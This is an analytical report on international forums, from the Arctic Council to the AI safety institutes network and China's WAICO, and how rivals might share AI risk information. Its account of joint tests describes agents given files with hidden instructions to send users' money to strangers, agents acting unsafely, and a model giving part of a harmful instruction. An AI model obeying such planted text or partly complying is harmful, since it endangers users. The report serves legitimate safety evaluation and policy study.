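The members of the Arctic Council are Canada, Denmark, Finland, Iceland, Norway, Russia, Sweden and the United States. Six organisations of Indigenous peoples are permanent participants. The states must consult them, but only the states decide, by consensus. The council's working groups study pollution, climate, wildlife, shipping and emergency response. Its founding declaration of 1996 excludes military security.

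Russia held the Arctic Council's rotating two-year chair when it invaded Ukraine. On 3 March 2022 the other seven states announced that their representatives would not travel to Russia for meetings and that they were pausing participation in all meetings of the council and its working groups. Russia could have blocked a council decision to suspend meetings, but the seven states did not need one to stop attending. A veto could not compel attendance in the NATO-Russia Council either.

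In June 2022 the seven Arctic Council members other than Russia resumed some projects that did not involve it. They needed no new consensus decision because all eight members had approved the council's work plan in 2021, before the invasion, and the seven limited themselves to projects already in it. They could not easily add new projects this way. Because consensus decisions remain valid after relations break down, a forum that agrees long work plans while relations are good can continue some of its work later.

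Russia handed the chair to Norway in May 2023 at a meeting that most delegates joined online. Later that year, all eight states agreed on guidelines that let the working groups resume through written procedures, in which members exchange drafts, comments and approvals without meeting. Early in 2024, they agreed that the groups could also meet by video. Russia took part again with its veto intact, while officials from the other governments avoided travelling to Russia or being photographed with Russian officials.

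Written procedure suits work that can be finished on paper, such as approving a report or project plan. It is slow, and people are unlikely to admit something embarrassing in a document that eight governments will read. The Soviet admiral who admitted his pilot's fault in a private naval review would probably not have done so in writing.

### The missing Russian data

Russia has about half of the Arctic's coastline, so omitting Russian measurements leaves a very large gap in data on the region. López-Blanco and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an increasingly biased view on Arctic change*, estimated how much this matters for land ecosystems. They compared conditions at a large network of Arctic research stations, such as temperature, snow, vegetation and soil carbon, with conditions across the whole Arctic, then repeated the comparison without the Russian stations. The remaining stations represented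 the Arctic markedly worse, largely because they no longer covered Siberia's forests. For some variables, the resulting error was about as large as the change scientists expect from global warming by the end of the century.

The Arctic Council's pause was only one cause of the loss, because the council does not run that network and Western governments and universities cut many other research ties with Russia in 2022. The study measures how well the stations represent the region and does not list the readings that went missing. Russian scientists may have kept recording throughout, in which case others could recover some of the data later, but not any measurements that nobody took.

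### Why one stopped and the other did not

| | IADC | Arctic Council |
|---|---|---|
| Seats | 13 space agencies | Eight states, with six Indigenous organisations as permanent participants |
| Chair | An agency, which also hosts the annual meeting | A state, for two years |
| Host or chair after the invasion | South Korea hosted in October 2022 | Russia held the chair until May 2023 |
| Ministers | No ministerial meetings in its terms | Foreign ministers normally meet every two years |
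| Military value of the information | Some: radars that track debris also track satellites | Mostly low, though data on sea and ice can help submarines |
| Effect of the invasion | Annual meetings continued | Full halt, then partial recovery |

Only the Arctic Council stopped, although both it and the space debris forum use consensus and give their members equal seats. Those features therefore cannot by themselves explain the difference. The military value of the information does not explain it either. Debris research is closer to military work than counting seabirds is, so military value would, if anything, have made the debris forum more likely to stop.

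Prominence explains more, because boycotting a prominent forum sends a stronger signal. Boycotting the Arctic Council while Russia chaired it sent the public a clear message. Hardly anyone outside the field would have noticed a boycott of the debris engineers' meeting in Jeju, and the boycotters would have lost data that protected their own satellites.

In both bodies, it mattered which state was host. The only IADC meeting known to have fallen through was the one China was to host after its missile test. The IADC recovered within three months because France could take over. The Arctic Council could not pass the chair to another state halfway through Russia's term without Russia's agreement. A forum that expects crises could name a substitute host in advance, or let a neutral secretariat run meetings when the chair is a party to the dispute.

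Membership may also explain the difference, independently of either body's rules. All seven of Russia's partners in the Arctic Council opposed the invasion and could isolate Russia by walking out together. The IADC also includes China and India, which had not joined Western sanctions, so a walkout by the Western agencies might have left Russia in a working forum with two other major space powers. Comparing only two bodies cannot show how much of the difference comes from membership and how much from the chair and the ministers.

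### What neither forum asks for

Both forums may have lasted only because they avoid the most sensitive information. The Arctic Council's founders excluded military security. The IADC lets each agency decide what to share, and it learned about China's missile test from the debris, as non-members did. If so, the two bodies show that rivals can go on discussing pollution and falling rocket stages, but they give little reason to expect rivals to discuss a dangerous failure in a secret AI programme.

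The objection is largely right about what the members exchange. Russia's account of its broken rocket stage is the best counterexample, but NASA could already see the fragments, and the explanation revealed nothing about Russian weapons. Some of the IADC's technical work is close to sensitive matters. Its protection group studies how fragments damage spacecraft, which could interest someone who wanted to damage one, and it keeps its protection manual internal. In 2022 the measurement group was still working on secure ways to exchange observations. The 1997 terms also let a member mark data as proprietary and restrict its use. These safeguards let members share moderately sensitive material, but they rely on the recipient's good faith.

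The objection is weaker as an explanation of why the forums survived. The Arctic Council dealt with harmless enough subjects and still stopped, as the US-China maritime talks did.

An AI forum could copy the re-entry campaigns more easily than the guidelines. Members could all test the same publicly available model and compare their results, as the space agencies compared their predictions for Tiangong-1. They would learn whose methods work without giving other members access to their own laboratories. The exercise would be more limited than the space agencies' version, because the agencies could check their predictions against the actual re-entry, while a model may still have a dangerous ability that no tester found.

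## The network of AI safety institutes, and whether to seat China

Government institutes from nine countries and the European Union have run joint tests of this kind. Their network includes the United States and many of its closest partners but not China, so it offers some evidence on whether members share more when a rival has no seat.

### Ten members and no public decision rule

Gina Raimondo, then US Commerce Secretary, launched the network at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). The members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy signed the Seoul statement behind the network but take part only through the EU. The United States chaired the institutes' first meeting, in San Francisco that November, according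 to DataGuidance's *Departments of Commerce and State launch International Network of AI Safety Institutes*.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission statement* (2024) lists four areas of work: research, testing, guidance on interpreting tests, and the inclusion of other countries. Members plan to share research findings and the results of their own tests "as appropriate", so each institute decides what to disclose. The statement does not provide for a chair or secretariat, or set rules for admitting members or making decisions. The official announcements of later changes to the network do not set out a decision rule either.

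Shortly before the San Francisco meeting, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) observed in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* that the network had no formal procedures for eligibility or decisions, and thought it was better understood as a gathering than as an organisation. That still seems fair. In February 2026 the members published eight points on which they agreed, such as stating the purpose of a test before running it. The members and the industry representatives at their meeting had not agreed on how flexible the templates for test reports should be, and the network listed that question as open, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*.

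The network works without a decision rule because its advice is not binding. Admitting a new member without one would be harder, since it is unclear whether a single objection could keep a country out.

### Three joint tests

The network has published three joint tests. The table combines the network's own reports with *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), a later study of who did what.

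| Test | Leaders | Models | Material | A main finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, late 2024 | United States, Britain, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | Three public benchmarks, one in 14 languages | Much better results in English than in Yoruba or Swahili |
| Languages and cybersecurity, February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, Britain | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B in the language part | Over 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, and cybersecurity tests | An AI scorer disagreed with people more than 5 per cent of the time in six languages |
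| AI agents, July 2025 | Singapore, Britain | Six roles filled by unnamed models | About 1,500 tasks in nine languages, and two cybersecurity benchmarks | Agents handled many tasks unsafely or failed at them |

In the pilot, three institutes ran one model on the same questions, met weekly and recorded the choices each team made. They knew that two of the three benchmarks were probably too easy to tell strong models apart, but this did not matter because the International Network of AI Safety Institutes wanted to learn how to run a test together rather than find new results.

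For the language part of the second test, Japan translated the prompts and Singapore ran them on its Moonshot software. An AI model scored the answers, and people who knew the languages checked the scores. The model's scores differed from theirs on 18.9 per cent of the Japanese answers and 15.0 per cent of the Telugu ones. Japanese is well documented, so these errors were not limited to languages with little training data. In Kiswahili, the two tested models' results differed by up to 31 percentage points, and a model sometimes added a disclaimer but still gave part of a harmful instruction.

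The third test concerned AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. The tools in the test were simulated. An agent might have to read a file containing a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger, and it passed if it did the user's task and ignored that instruction. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the agents passed about 40 per cent of the English tasks. The best result in any language was about 57 per cent for one model and 35 per cent for the other. A few combinations of model and type of risk reached 60 to 70 per cent, compared with about 99 per cent in the earlier test of conversations.

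Those pass rates measure more than safety. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains that an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or, on some tasks, if it could not operate the tools. The two tests also used different models and covered different subjects, so the fall from 99 per cent is only a rough indication that agents are harder to make safe. The two AI models used as judges disagreed with human reviewers in about 23 and 28 per cent of cases, usually because they were too lenient.

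In the cybersecurity part, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two further models on the same benchmarks and then each varied different settings. Doubling the text an agent could process, from 2.5 to 5 million tokens, produced almost no extra successes. Faults in the test computers affected 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks the agents failed. An evaluator who missed such faults could underestimate what a model can do, so this is useful safety information even though it reveals nothing dangerous.

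### What members gave each other

The institutes exchanged test questions, translations, simulated tools, scoring instructions and results, and divided up the transcripts of the cybersecurity tests for analysis. The models named in the first two tests have published weights, so anyone can download and run them. Adan and colleagues compiled the institutes' roles, and none of these involved giving the others access to an unreleased model. Most of the questions came from public collections, and the network published its findings. The only clear contribution of private material was a cybersecurity benchmark that France had developed internally and brought to the second test.

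Two members did some of the more sensitive work together. *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty* (Hersey, 2024) reports that the American and British institutes had jointly tested a model from the US company Anthropic by November 2024. This fits Thurnherr's advice on the most sensitive results.

Members may also exchange sensitive information that they never publish. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a July 2026 post by Canada's institute (ISED), lists the network's members among the bodies that could receive jailbreak results. These results describe ways around a model's safeguards and could help an attacker. The post recommends sending them securely but does not say that any institute has done so. Five months earlier, the network still listed what evaluators should share among its open questions.

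### Unequal work among members

Some members have much more control over the tests than others, although their seats appear equal. Adan and colleagues examined each institute's documented role. Singapore and Britain led and ran models in all three tests, and Australia ran models in both tests in which it had a recorded role. Kenya and Canada each contributed to two tests, but neither is recorded as running a model.

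Kenya's role grew. In the second test, it checked answers in Kiswahili and wrote the analysis for that language. In the third, it also wrote ten new tasks on fraud, including phishing and impersonation. Singapore then ran Kenya's tasks and supplied the scoring instructions. The AI judges disagreed with people most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenyan reviewers were therefore well placed to notice errors in Kiswahili, but they had little control over the scoring.

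The study cannot show whether Kenya or Canada wanted to run models, and a published report may omit some of their work. Canada's similar role suggests that national income is not the whole explanation. But even without formal tiers, an institute that depends on another's computers and methods has less influence than its seat implies.

### The United States steps back

The United States, the network's strongest member, became less involved within months. It chaired the launch and helped lead the pilot, but its only recorded contribution to the second test was advice on the cybersecurity analysis, and Adan and colleagues found little evidence of that advice. The title page of the full language report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), does not list the United States as a participant. It took no part in the third test.

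After Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025, his administration changed the US institute's name and instructions. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to work on AI security and help industry develop voluntary standards. The timing suggests that the policy change reduced American participation, but UK AISI gave no reason for the US absence in its account of the third test. A week after the launch, Hersey had already reported doubts about the US institute's future.

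The United States stayed in the network and, in December 2025, hosted a meeting in San Diego where members confirmed a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* gave long-term priorities and the pace of AI development as the reasons for the change. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) drew attention to the removal of "safety". American policy may have contributed to the removal, but Britain, the network's new coordinator, had already renamed its own institute the AI Security Institute.

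The American institute, which is housed in the US standards agency NIST, has since stated its purpose in openly competitive terms. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the institute takes part in the network to promote practices that encourage innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

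The network published three joint tests in nine months, but Adan and colleagues found no fourth by October 2026. Its members continued to meet, most recently in Seoul in July 2026, and completed their first common guidance. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) builds on a draft American guide, so the United States still has considerable influence. The guidance excludes attempts to break a model's safeguards and leaves detailed advice on testing agents to other publications. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the members plan to focus particularly on agents next.

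This decline is milder than the halts in the forums between rivals, since the institutes still meet and publish, but no war or boycott caused it. Allies can lose interest in a forum after an election in one country, and excluding China does not prevent that.

### Who could sit for China

The network grew out of a statement by governments in Seoul that China did not join. Adan, Guest and Araujo expected the United States and its allies to be reluctant to admit the Chinese government. They suggested seats for prominent Chinese individuals, university centres or organisations doing technical research on AI safety.

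One candidate for a seat is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese research bodies launched in February 2025 as a counterpart to the foreign institutes. Its participants include Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, either of which could also take its own seat. A Chinese company such as Zhipu AI could also join, but only as an observer under the 2024 proposal.

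A university centre representing China could compare test methods without raising the question of the Chinese state's rank. But it could not commit the government to anything and might know little about a secret programme. China's debris experts similarly had little influence over the military that destroyed the satellite in 2007. A ministry could speak for the state, but the United States would find it much harder to accept.

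### Keeping the network to allies

The case for excluding China is that members can speak more freely without a rival present. An AI company may also be more willing to let its government test a model if the results will not reach a foreign competitor. Thurnherr warns that a leak could help a rival state catch up with the leading companies.

How much excluding China reduces the risk of a leak or misuse depends on how trustworthy the existing members are. Suppose an institute sends a sensitive report to the other nine, and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of leaking or misusing it. The chance that at least one does so is about 9 per cent. Adding a Chinese recipient with a 10 per cent chance would raise the total to 18 per cent. If each existing recipient has a 3 per cent chance instead, adding the Chinese recipient would raise the total from 24 to 32 per cent. Excluding China would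 therefore cut the risk by about half in the first case and about a quarter in the second.

Excluding China also reduces the benefit of sharing. A warning about a flaw in how developers confine AI agents is most useful to states whose companies build the most advanced agents. Kenya's institute might learn from it, but could do little to prevent an accident in a Chinese laboratory. The gain from a safer rival (G in the condition for sharing set out earlier) would be largest from sharing with China, the state the network leaves out.

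The record so far does not show that excluding China has led the members as a group to share much more. They could have invited a Chinese institute to almost all of their published tests without revealing a serious secret, although France might have withheld its benchmark. Exclusion may still matter for private exchanges or more sensitive tests in the future. A group of two or three trusted institutes seems better suited than all ten to sharing jailbreak methods or test results on unreleased models.

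### Tiered membership

In their 2024 proposal, Adan and colleagues try to admit more countries without giving all of them the same access. Core members would be countries with established institutes and strong cybersecurity. They would vote, lead working groups and see all shared material. Associates would join working groups and see selected material, but would have no vote. Observers, including companies and universities, would join particular projects.

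Associate status is mainly for countries whose work on AI safety is just beginning, but the proposal would also allow it for a country with a substantial programme that core members distrust. China might then rank below Kenya, whose institute has no record of running a model in the joint tests. Russia complained of second-class treatment in the NATO-Russia Council even though it had an equal seat and a veto. China would have a stronger complaint, because its lower rank would be written into the rules.

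Tiered membership worked better in the space debris committee, but its recent associate members, Australia and Spain, were newcomers, while China had long been a full member. A newcomer may accept a lower rank to get access to established experts, but a leading AI power gains less from that access and loses more prestige.

Losing a vote would matter little while the network only issues advice. Restrictions on what associates could read would matter more, and members could apply them without ranking countries. The proposal's temporary working groups could help with this. A Chinese institute could join a group that only compares tests of one public model, with the same rights as everyone else in it, while sensitive work continued elsewhere.

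The proposal's secretariat would add another tier. The most developed institutes, probably those of Britain and the United States, would hold permanent positions, while one to three other core members took turns. This would have given the United States a permanent position shortly before it withdrew from joint testing. If every position rotated, the network would depend less on any one government's policy.

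### A wider forum with China inside

*The Forum on AI Risk and Resilience (FAIRR)*, a memo from the American think tank Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), proposes a broader body. The memo's latest sources date from 2023, before the institutes' network existed. The forum would operate under the G20, the group of major economies that includes both China and the United States. It would also admit any other state, such as the United Arab Emirates, that is home to an AI company above a certain level of computing power.

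The forum would set non-binding standards on criminal and terrorist misuse of AI, social harms such as discrimination, and uses that interfere with other states. Members would review each other's regulators, as finance ministries do in bodies that supervise banking and fight money laundering. These tasks overlap only partly with the institutes' technical work, so the forum could exist alongside their network.

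Companies above the threshold would vote, but states together would have twice as many votes. Each state would have at least one vote, and its share would depend on how many of these companies it hosts. With 20 states and 15 companies (eight American, five Chinese, one French and one Emirati), the United States and its companies would together hold about 35 per cent of the votes, and China and its companies about 22 per cent. If adopting a standard required 70 per cent of the votes, the American side could block any standard alone, while the Chinese side would need help. SCSP does not specify the share required. China might refuse to join if it could be outvoted, and the United States might refuse if China could block everything.

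SCSP argues that China's participation would be worthwhile even if the members became deadlocked, because China would be less likely to rally other countries around a rival forum with different rules. Later events partly support this argument, since China founded the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai after the institutes excluded it. But a seat might not have stopped China, which was already a member of the World Bank when it led the creation of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. A state that cannot get what it wants in one forum has more reason to build another, so deadlock could encourage the rival forum that SCSP wants to prevent.

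The argument for seating China is also mainly that it would prevent a rival forum, which would not lead anyone to report an accident. Members of a deadlocked body could still choose to share information with each other, but they would probably send experts less often if meetings achieved nothing else.

### What needs no vote

The institutes can share some material with China without deciding whether to admit it. Thurnherr's lowest-risk tier includes definitions of AI incidents, standards for tests and risk management, testing software, and lessons about running an institute. Any member can publish its own work on these subjects, and several have done so. The testing software from Britain (Inspect) and Singapore (Moonshot) is public, as are the network's guidance and the reports of the joint tests.

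Incident definitions would be especially useful, because the United States and China need to know what their new incident channel is for. Publishing complete test sets is riskier, even when the questions are harmless, because developers can train a model on them and make its later scores meaningless. Canada's institute therefore recommends publishing methods but holding back a large part of the questions, along with data on weapons and techniques for attacking models.

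If the network only publishes its work, its members learn nothing from China, and Chinese researchers cannot ask why a test failed or help design the next one. A parallel test could solve part of this problem. Australia ran tests in Mandarin for the network's second exercise, using models that anyone can download. A Chinese institute could repeat these tests with the published method, have native speakers check the scores, and release its own results. If the results differed, both sides would have a specific technical question to discuss, without either having needed access to the other's secrets.

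## The United Nations panel and dialogue, and the Shanghai organisation

China has no seat in the network of AI safety institutes, but it has the same voting power as the United States in the United Nations (UN) General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote. In August 2025 the Assembly created a scientific panel and a conference on AI, which are open to participants from both countries. Eleven months later, China and 28 other states founded a separate organisation in Shanghai. None of China's main competitors in building advanced AI has joined it.

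### One resolution, two bodies

Both UN bodies are based on resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who publish a yearly report on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of up to two days, where governments discuss AI with companies, researchers and civil society groups.

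The resolution confines both bodies to non-military AI. The Arctic Council's founders also excluded military matters, but military and non-military uses are harder to separate in AI, because a model that finds faults in civilian software can also find them in an enemy's network. The resolution directs the panel to synthesise and analyse "existing research", and gives neither body the power to make a government or company report an accident or hand over test results.

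### Choosing forty experts

The UN Secretary-General invited applications under published criteria and recommended 40 people to the General Assembly, whose members made the appointments. There were more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Governments could nominate experts, but those appointed serve in a personal capacity. Candidates had to disclose financial, professional and personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and panel members must continue to do so.

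No more than two members may have the same nationality or affiliation, so American and Chinese nationals can hold at most four of the 40 seats. That share is small compared with the two countries' share of computing power. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports the panel's estimate that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent. The limit stops either country from dominating the panel. It also means that few members are likely to have first-hand knowledge of how the most advanced systems fail, although experts of other nationalities may work in American or Chinese laboratories.

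The panel must elect one co-chair from a developing country and one from a developed country. It may also elect up to three vice-chairs. Its first co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist.

The resolution does not say how the 40 members adopt a report. If they disagree about a risk, they could vote, print both views, or soften the wording until nobody objects, and readers would interpret the result differently in each case. When the Assembly appointed the panel, Britain's representative asked the members to agree on and publish how they would write reports, use evidence and handle differences of opinion.

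### An outvoted objection

The Assembly appointed the panel by 117 votes to 2, for a term from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States requested the recorded vote, and only it and Paraguay voted against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states were not recorded in the count. China, Russia and US allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, according to The Pioneer's *UN panel on impact of artificial intelligence*.

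The US representative objected to the panel "as currently constituted" and called both bodies a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Yet the UN General Assembly had adopted the resolution creating them without a vote, according to its records. Donald Trump was president both times, so a change of government does not explain why the United States let the resolution pass in August but opposed the appointments the following February.

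Ukraine supported the panel but had serious reservations about the expert Russia had nominated. Its representative said the expert managed a leading state-owned bank and had close links with other Russian institutions. The Assembly voted on the whole list, so Ukraine could not reject one expert without rejecting the other 39, and it abstained.

Under consensus, either the United States or Ukraine could have blocked the appointments. The majority vote let the panel start work despite the objection of the United States, which has the most advanced AI industry. The vote could not make the US government support the panel or American companies answer its questions. The United States still sent an official to the Global Dialogue in July.

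### Two days in Geneva

The Dialogue held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, chaired it. Tanner and colleagues describe it as the first international AI forum in which all 193 member states sat with companies, researchers and civil society.

The United States took part at working level. Its speaker, Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, stressed AI adoption and economic growth. Washington argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while China presented its cheap, open-source models as a public good that could reduce inequality between countries, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*, which relays a Reuters report.

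Six months of consultations before the session had produced more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help with the skills, computing and institutions that a country needs to use AI. Most other groups put safety first. The governments' choice is unsurprising, because only a few of the forum's 193 states have companies that build advanced models. The others have no laboratory accidents to report, but many need training and computers. When every state has an equal say over the agenda, incident reports compete for time with subjects that matter more to most of them.

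The two co-chairs identify the main topics and write a summary of each session. States do not adopt the summary, so they cannot veto it and are not committed to its contents. The resolution also calls for the second session's co-chairs to consult governments and "agree on common understandings" about priorities for governing AI, which is harder. It does not specify whether one objection would prevent an understanding from counting as common. If it would, the United States and China could each block what the other most wanted to include.

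The resolution describes the Dialogue as annual but schedules only one more session, in New York in 2027, which Tanner and colleagues date to May. After that, the Assembly may decide whether to continue the Dialogue and the panel when it reviews the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement on digital cooperation that both bodies come from. The review is due during the Assembly's 82nd session, which opens in September 2027. The panel's members would still have more than a year of their term left then, but the Dialogue could end without any state proposing to close it. New START's commission also lost its legal basis when the treaty expired, but that treaty had run for 15 years.

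### Who approves a scientific report

Governments do not approve the UN panel's reports, but they do approve those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science. Scientists write a long report, which governments accept as a whole. The scientists also draft a summary for policymakers, and government delegates must approve each line by consensus. The scientists attend to object to any wording that contradicts the long report.

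This procedure makes it difficult for a government to dismiss the findings later, because its own delegates agreed to every sentence. It also lets a government remove sentences it dislikes. In 2014, delegates in Berlin cut figures showing emissions by country income group from a summary, although the figures remained in the longer report.

If the United States and China had to approve an AI report line by line, they would probably remove a good deal. China might object to a sentence about the dangers of publishing a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it, and the United States might object to one about the benefits of regulation. Approval would also take time, and evidence about AI soon goes out of date. The UN panel presented its preliminary report less than five months after its appointment. The report warns that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act.

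The International AI Safety Report limits government influence in another way. Governments commissioned it after the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. They nominate advisers who comment on drafts, but the experts who write the report do not need the advisers' agreement. Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the UN panel.

| | IPCC summary for policymakers | UN panel's report | International AI Safety Report |
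|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | Climate scientists | 40 experts appointed by the General Assembly | Experts under one chair |
| Role of governments | Approve each line by consensus | Nominate candidates, appoint members and hear the results | Nominate advisers, who comment on drafts |
| Can one government block a sentence? | Yes | No | No |
| Have governments committed themselves to the findings? | Yes, to the wording | No | No |

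Tanner and colleagues summarise a closed discussion in July without naming the speakers. Experts there thought that the two AI reports were helping different forums converge on a shared list of risks. Both reports cover disruption to jobs, biological threats and effects on people's autonomy, and both identify gaps in how developers measure and reduce risks before releasing a system. Because the reports share a chair and draw on much of the same research, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent reports would be.

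Participants also said that the International AI Safety Report's categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk appear in Chinese AI law and influence what is tracked under it. SB 53, California's law on reporting AI incidents, draws on the report too. If the participants are right about China, a public report has given lawmakers in China and the United States some of the same terms for describing AI failures. Neither government had to disclose anything or get the other's consent. Common categories would make incident reports easier to compare, but they don't give anyone an incentive to share those reports.

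### Independence and access

Tanner and colleagues list a 2026 article by Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and others, *The UN scientific panel on AI's preliminary report does not establish its independence*, whose title states the main criticism. This criticism matters most for a body like the panel, because no government has endorsed its wording and its authority depends on trust in the authors.

The panel's members do not represent governments, no country or employer can have more than two of them, and they must declare their interests. These rules offer some protection, but declaring a conflict of interest does not remove it, and Ukraine's complaint about the Russian nominee shows how easily a government can doubt an expert nominated by a rival. In the summary of its report, the panel promises to assess the evidence without undue optimism or pessimism. Readers cannot judge whether it has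 kept this promise without knowing how the members settle disagreements, so Britain's request for published procedures was sensible.

The co-chairs have offered a partial answer by declining to recommend policies, which they argue would politicise the panel's role as a source of evidence. This protects the panel from accusations of favouring one country's laws, but its choice of subjects can still be political. China's representative had urged the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue", and the preliminary report says that the divide in AI comes from unequal capacity to influence its development as well as unequal access to it. This may simply reflect the evidence, but a sceptical government could see it as a response to pressure from the states that voted for the panel.

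The UN panel's independence limits what its members can disclose. An expert who serves in a personal capacity has no authority to reveal a government's unpublished incident reports, and an expert from a company usually owes it confidentiality. By contrast, Russian officials on the space debris committee could explain why their rocket stage had exploded, because they spoke for the agency responsible. If the UN panel seated officials, it might have better access to such information, but it would lose much of its claim to independence.

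### How the Shanghai organisation began

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in a speech in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. President Xi Jinping promoted it to Asian and Pacific leaders in South Korea that November, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). Representatives of 29 states signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026.

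WAICO is an independent organisation of governments headquartered in Shanghai, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). It follows the purposes of the UN Charter but is not a UN body. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. The next day he called WAICO a "natural development" of an AI governance initiative that Xi had announced in 2023, according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*. He added that every nation needed a seat at the table.

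*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from RCC, a group of communications authorities in the former Soviet region, lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making different systems work together, and supporting open-source software. Sharing accounts of AI failures is not on the list, though WAICO also aims to promote safe and trustworthy AI. According to Zakon.kz, Kazakhstan describes WAICO's work on common approaches as limited to civilian uses.

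Some members have commercial aims. Russia's deputy prime minister, Dmitry Grigorenko, told Interfax that membership would help promote Russian technology in foreign markets. He also said that Russia could share its experience as well as learn from others because it has its own large language models. A government that hopes to sell its models through WAICO has a reason to describe their strengths there and keep quiet about how they fail.

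At the launch, Xi promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, and AI cooperation centres with groups such as the African Union and the League of Arab States, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). He also promised to help introduce a Chinese weather-warning system in 30 countries. These are China's own promises, which it could carry out without WAICO.

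### Who signed and who stayed away

Eight more states (Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam) signed on 30 and 31 July 2026, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry counted 38 founding members, the Chinese news outlet Yicai reported.

The United States, Britain, Japan, India and every member of the European Union were missing from the first 29 signatories. So were Canada, South Korea, Israel, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, all of which have notable AI industries or research, and none of them was among the eight that followed. The UN panel estimates that all countries other than the United States and China together have about a tenth of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. WAICO's members therefore have at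 most about a quarter of it, and China has most of that.

Participants in the July discussion called the organisation "more of an optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments. They said it had few high-level signatories, no Western participants and few African ones. The claim about Africa is wrong, since ten of the first 29 signatories were African, as AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) reports, and so were three of the next eight. The claim about rank is debatable, since deputy prime ministers from Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan signed, according to the Chinese ministry.

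The participants' view of commitments is better supported. They thought China had so far done more for other countries by releasing open-source models than by making diplomatic promises. These releases also help safety researchers, because an institute in a rival state can download a model and test it without China's permission. But a published model does not show what went wrong during its training, or what the developer's unreleased models can do.

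Some WAICO members are rivals. Georgia fought a war with Russia in 2008, and Vietnam and China both claim islands in the South China Sea. But neither Georgia nor Vietnam competes with its larger neighbour to build the most advanced AI, so their membership is a poor test of whether leading AI rivals would confide in each other.

Kenya is the only one of the 37 named signatories that also belongs to the network of AI safety institutes. It could bring the network's published methods to Shanghai, and perhaps tell the other institutes how WAICO works. Kenya's position would become awkward if either side began to share confidential material, since each would worry about what Kenya passed to the other. The network might then keep its more sensitive work to a smaller group, as the American and British institutes did when they tested an Anthropic model together.

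### The founding agreement

China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua, and the foreign ministry said China was the first member to do so. Russia's government accepted the agreement later that month, according to the Russian broadcaster Vesti. The Russian business site Klerk.ru says the agreement takes effect on 26 November 2026, but it gives the same date for the Russian government's decree, so the date may apply only to Russia.

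Klerk.ru also reports that Russia's foreign ministry has published the agreement. The Chinese ministry's account of the signing and RCC's summary describe WAICO's aims, but neither explains how members vote, who pays, or how a state can join or leave. It is therefore unclear from these accounts how much influence China has over the organisation beyond its role as founder and host.

The voting rule will matter if members try to adopt common standards. Under consensus, 38 members would agree on a proposal about one time in seven, given the unrealistic assumptions used earlier. China might prefer a majority rule if it expects most members to support its proposals, but Russia, Brazil and Indonesia could then lose votes on standards that affect their own companies.

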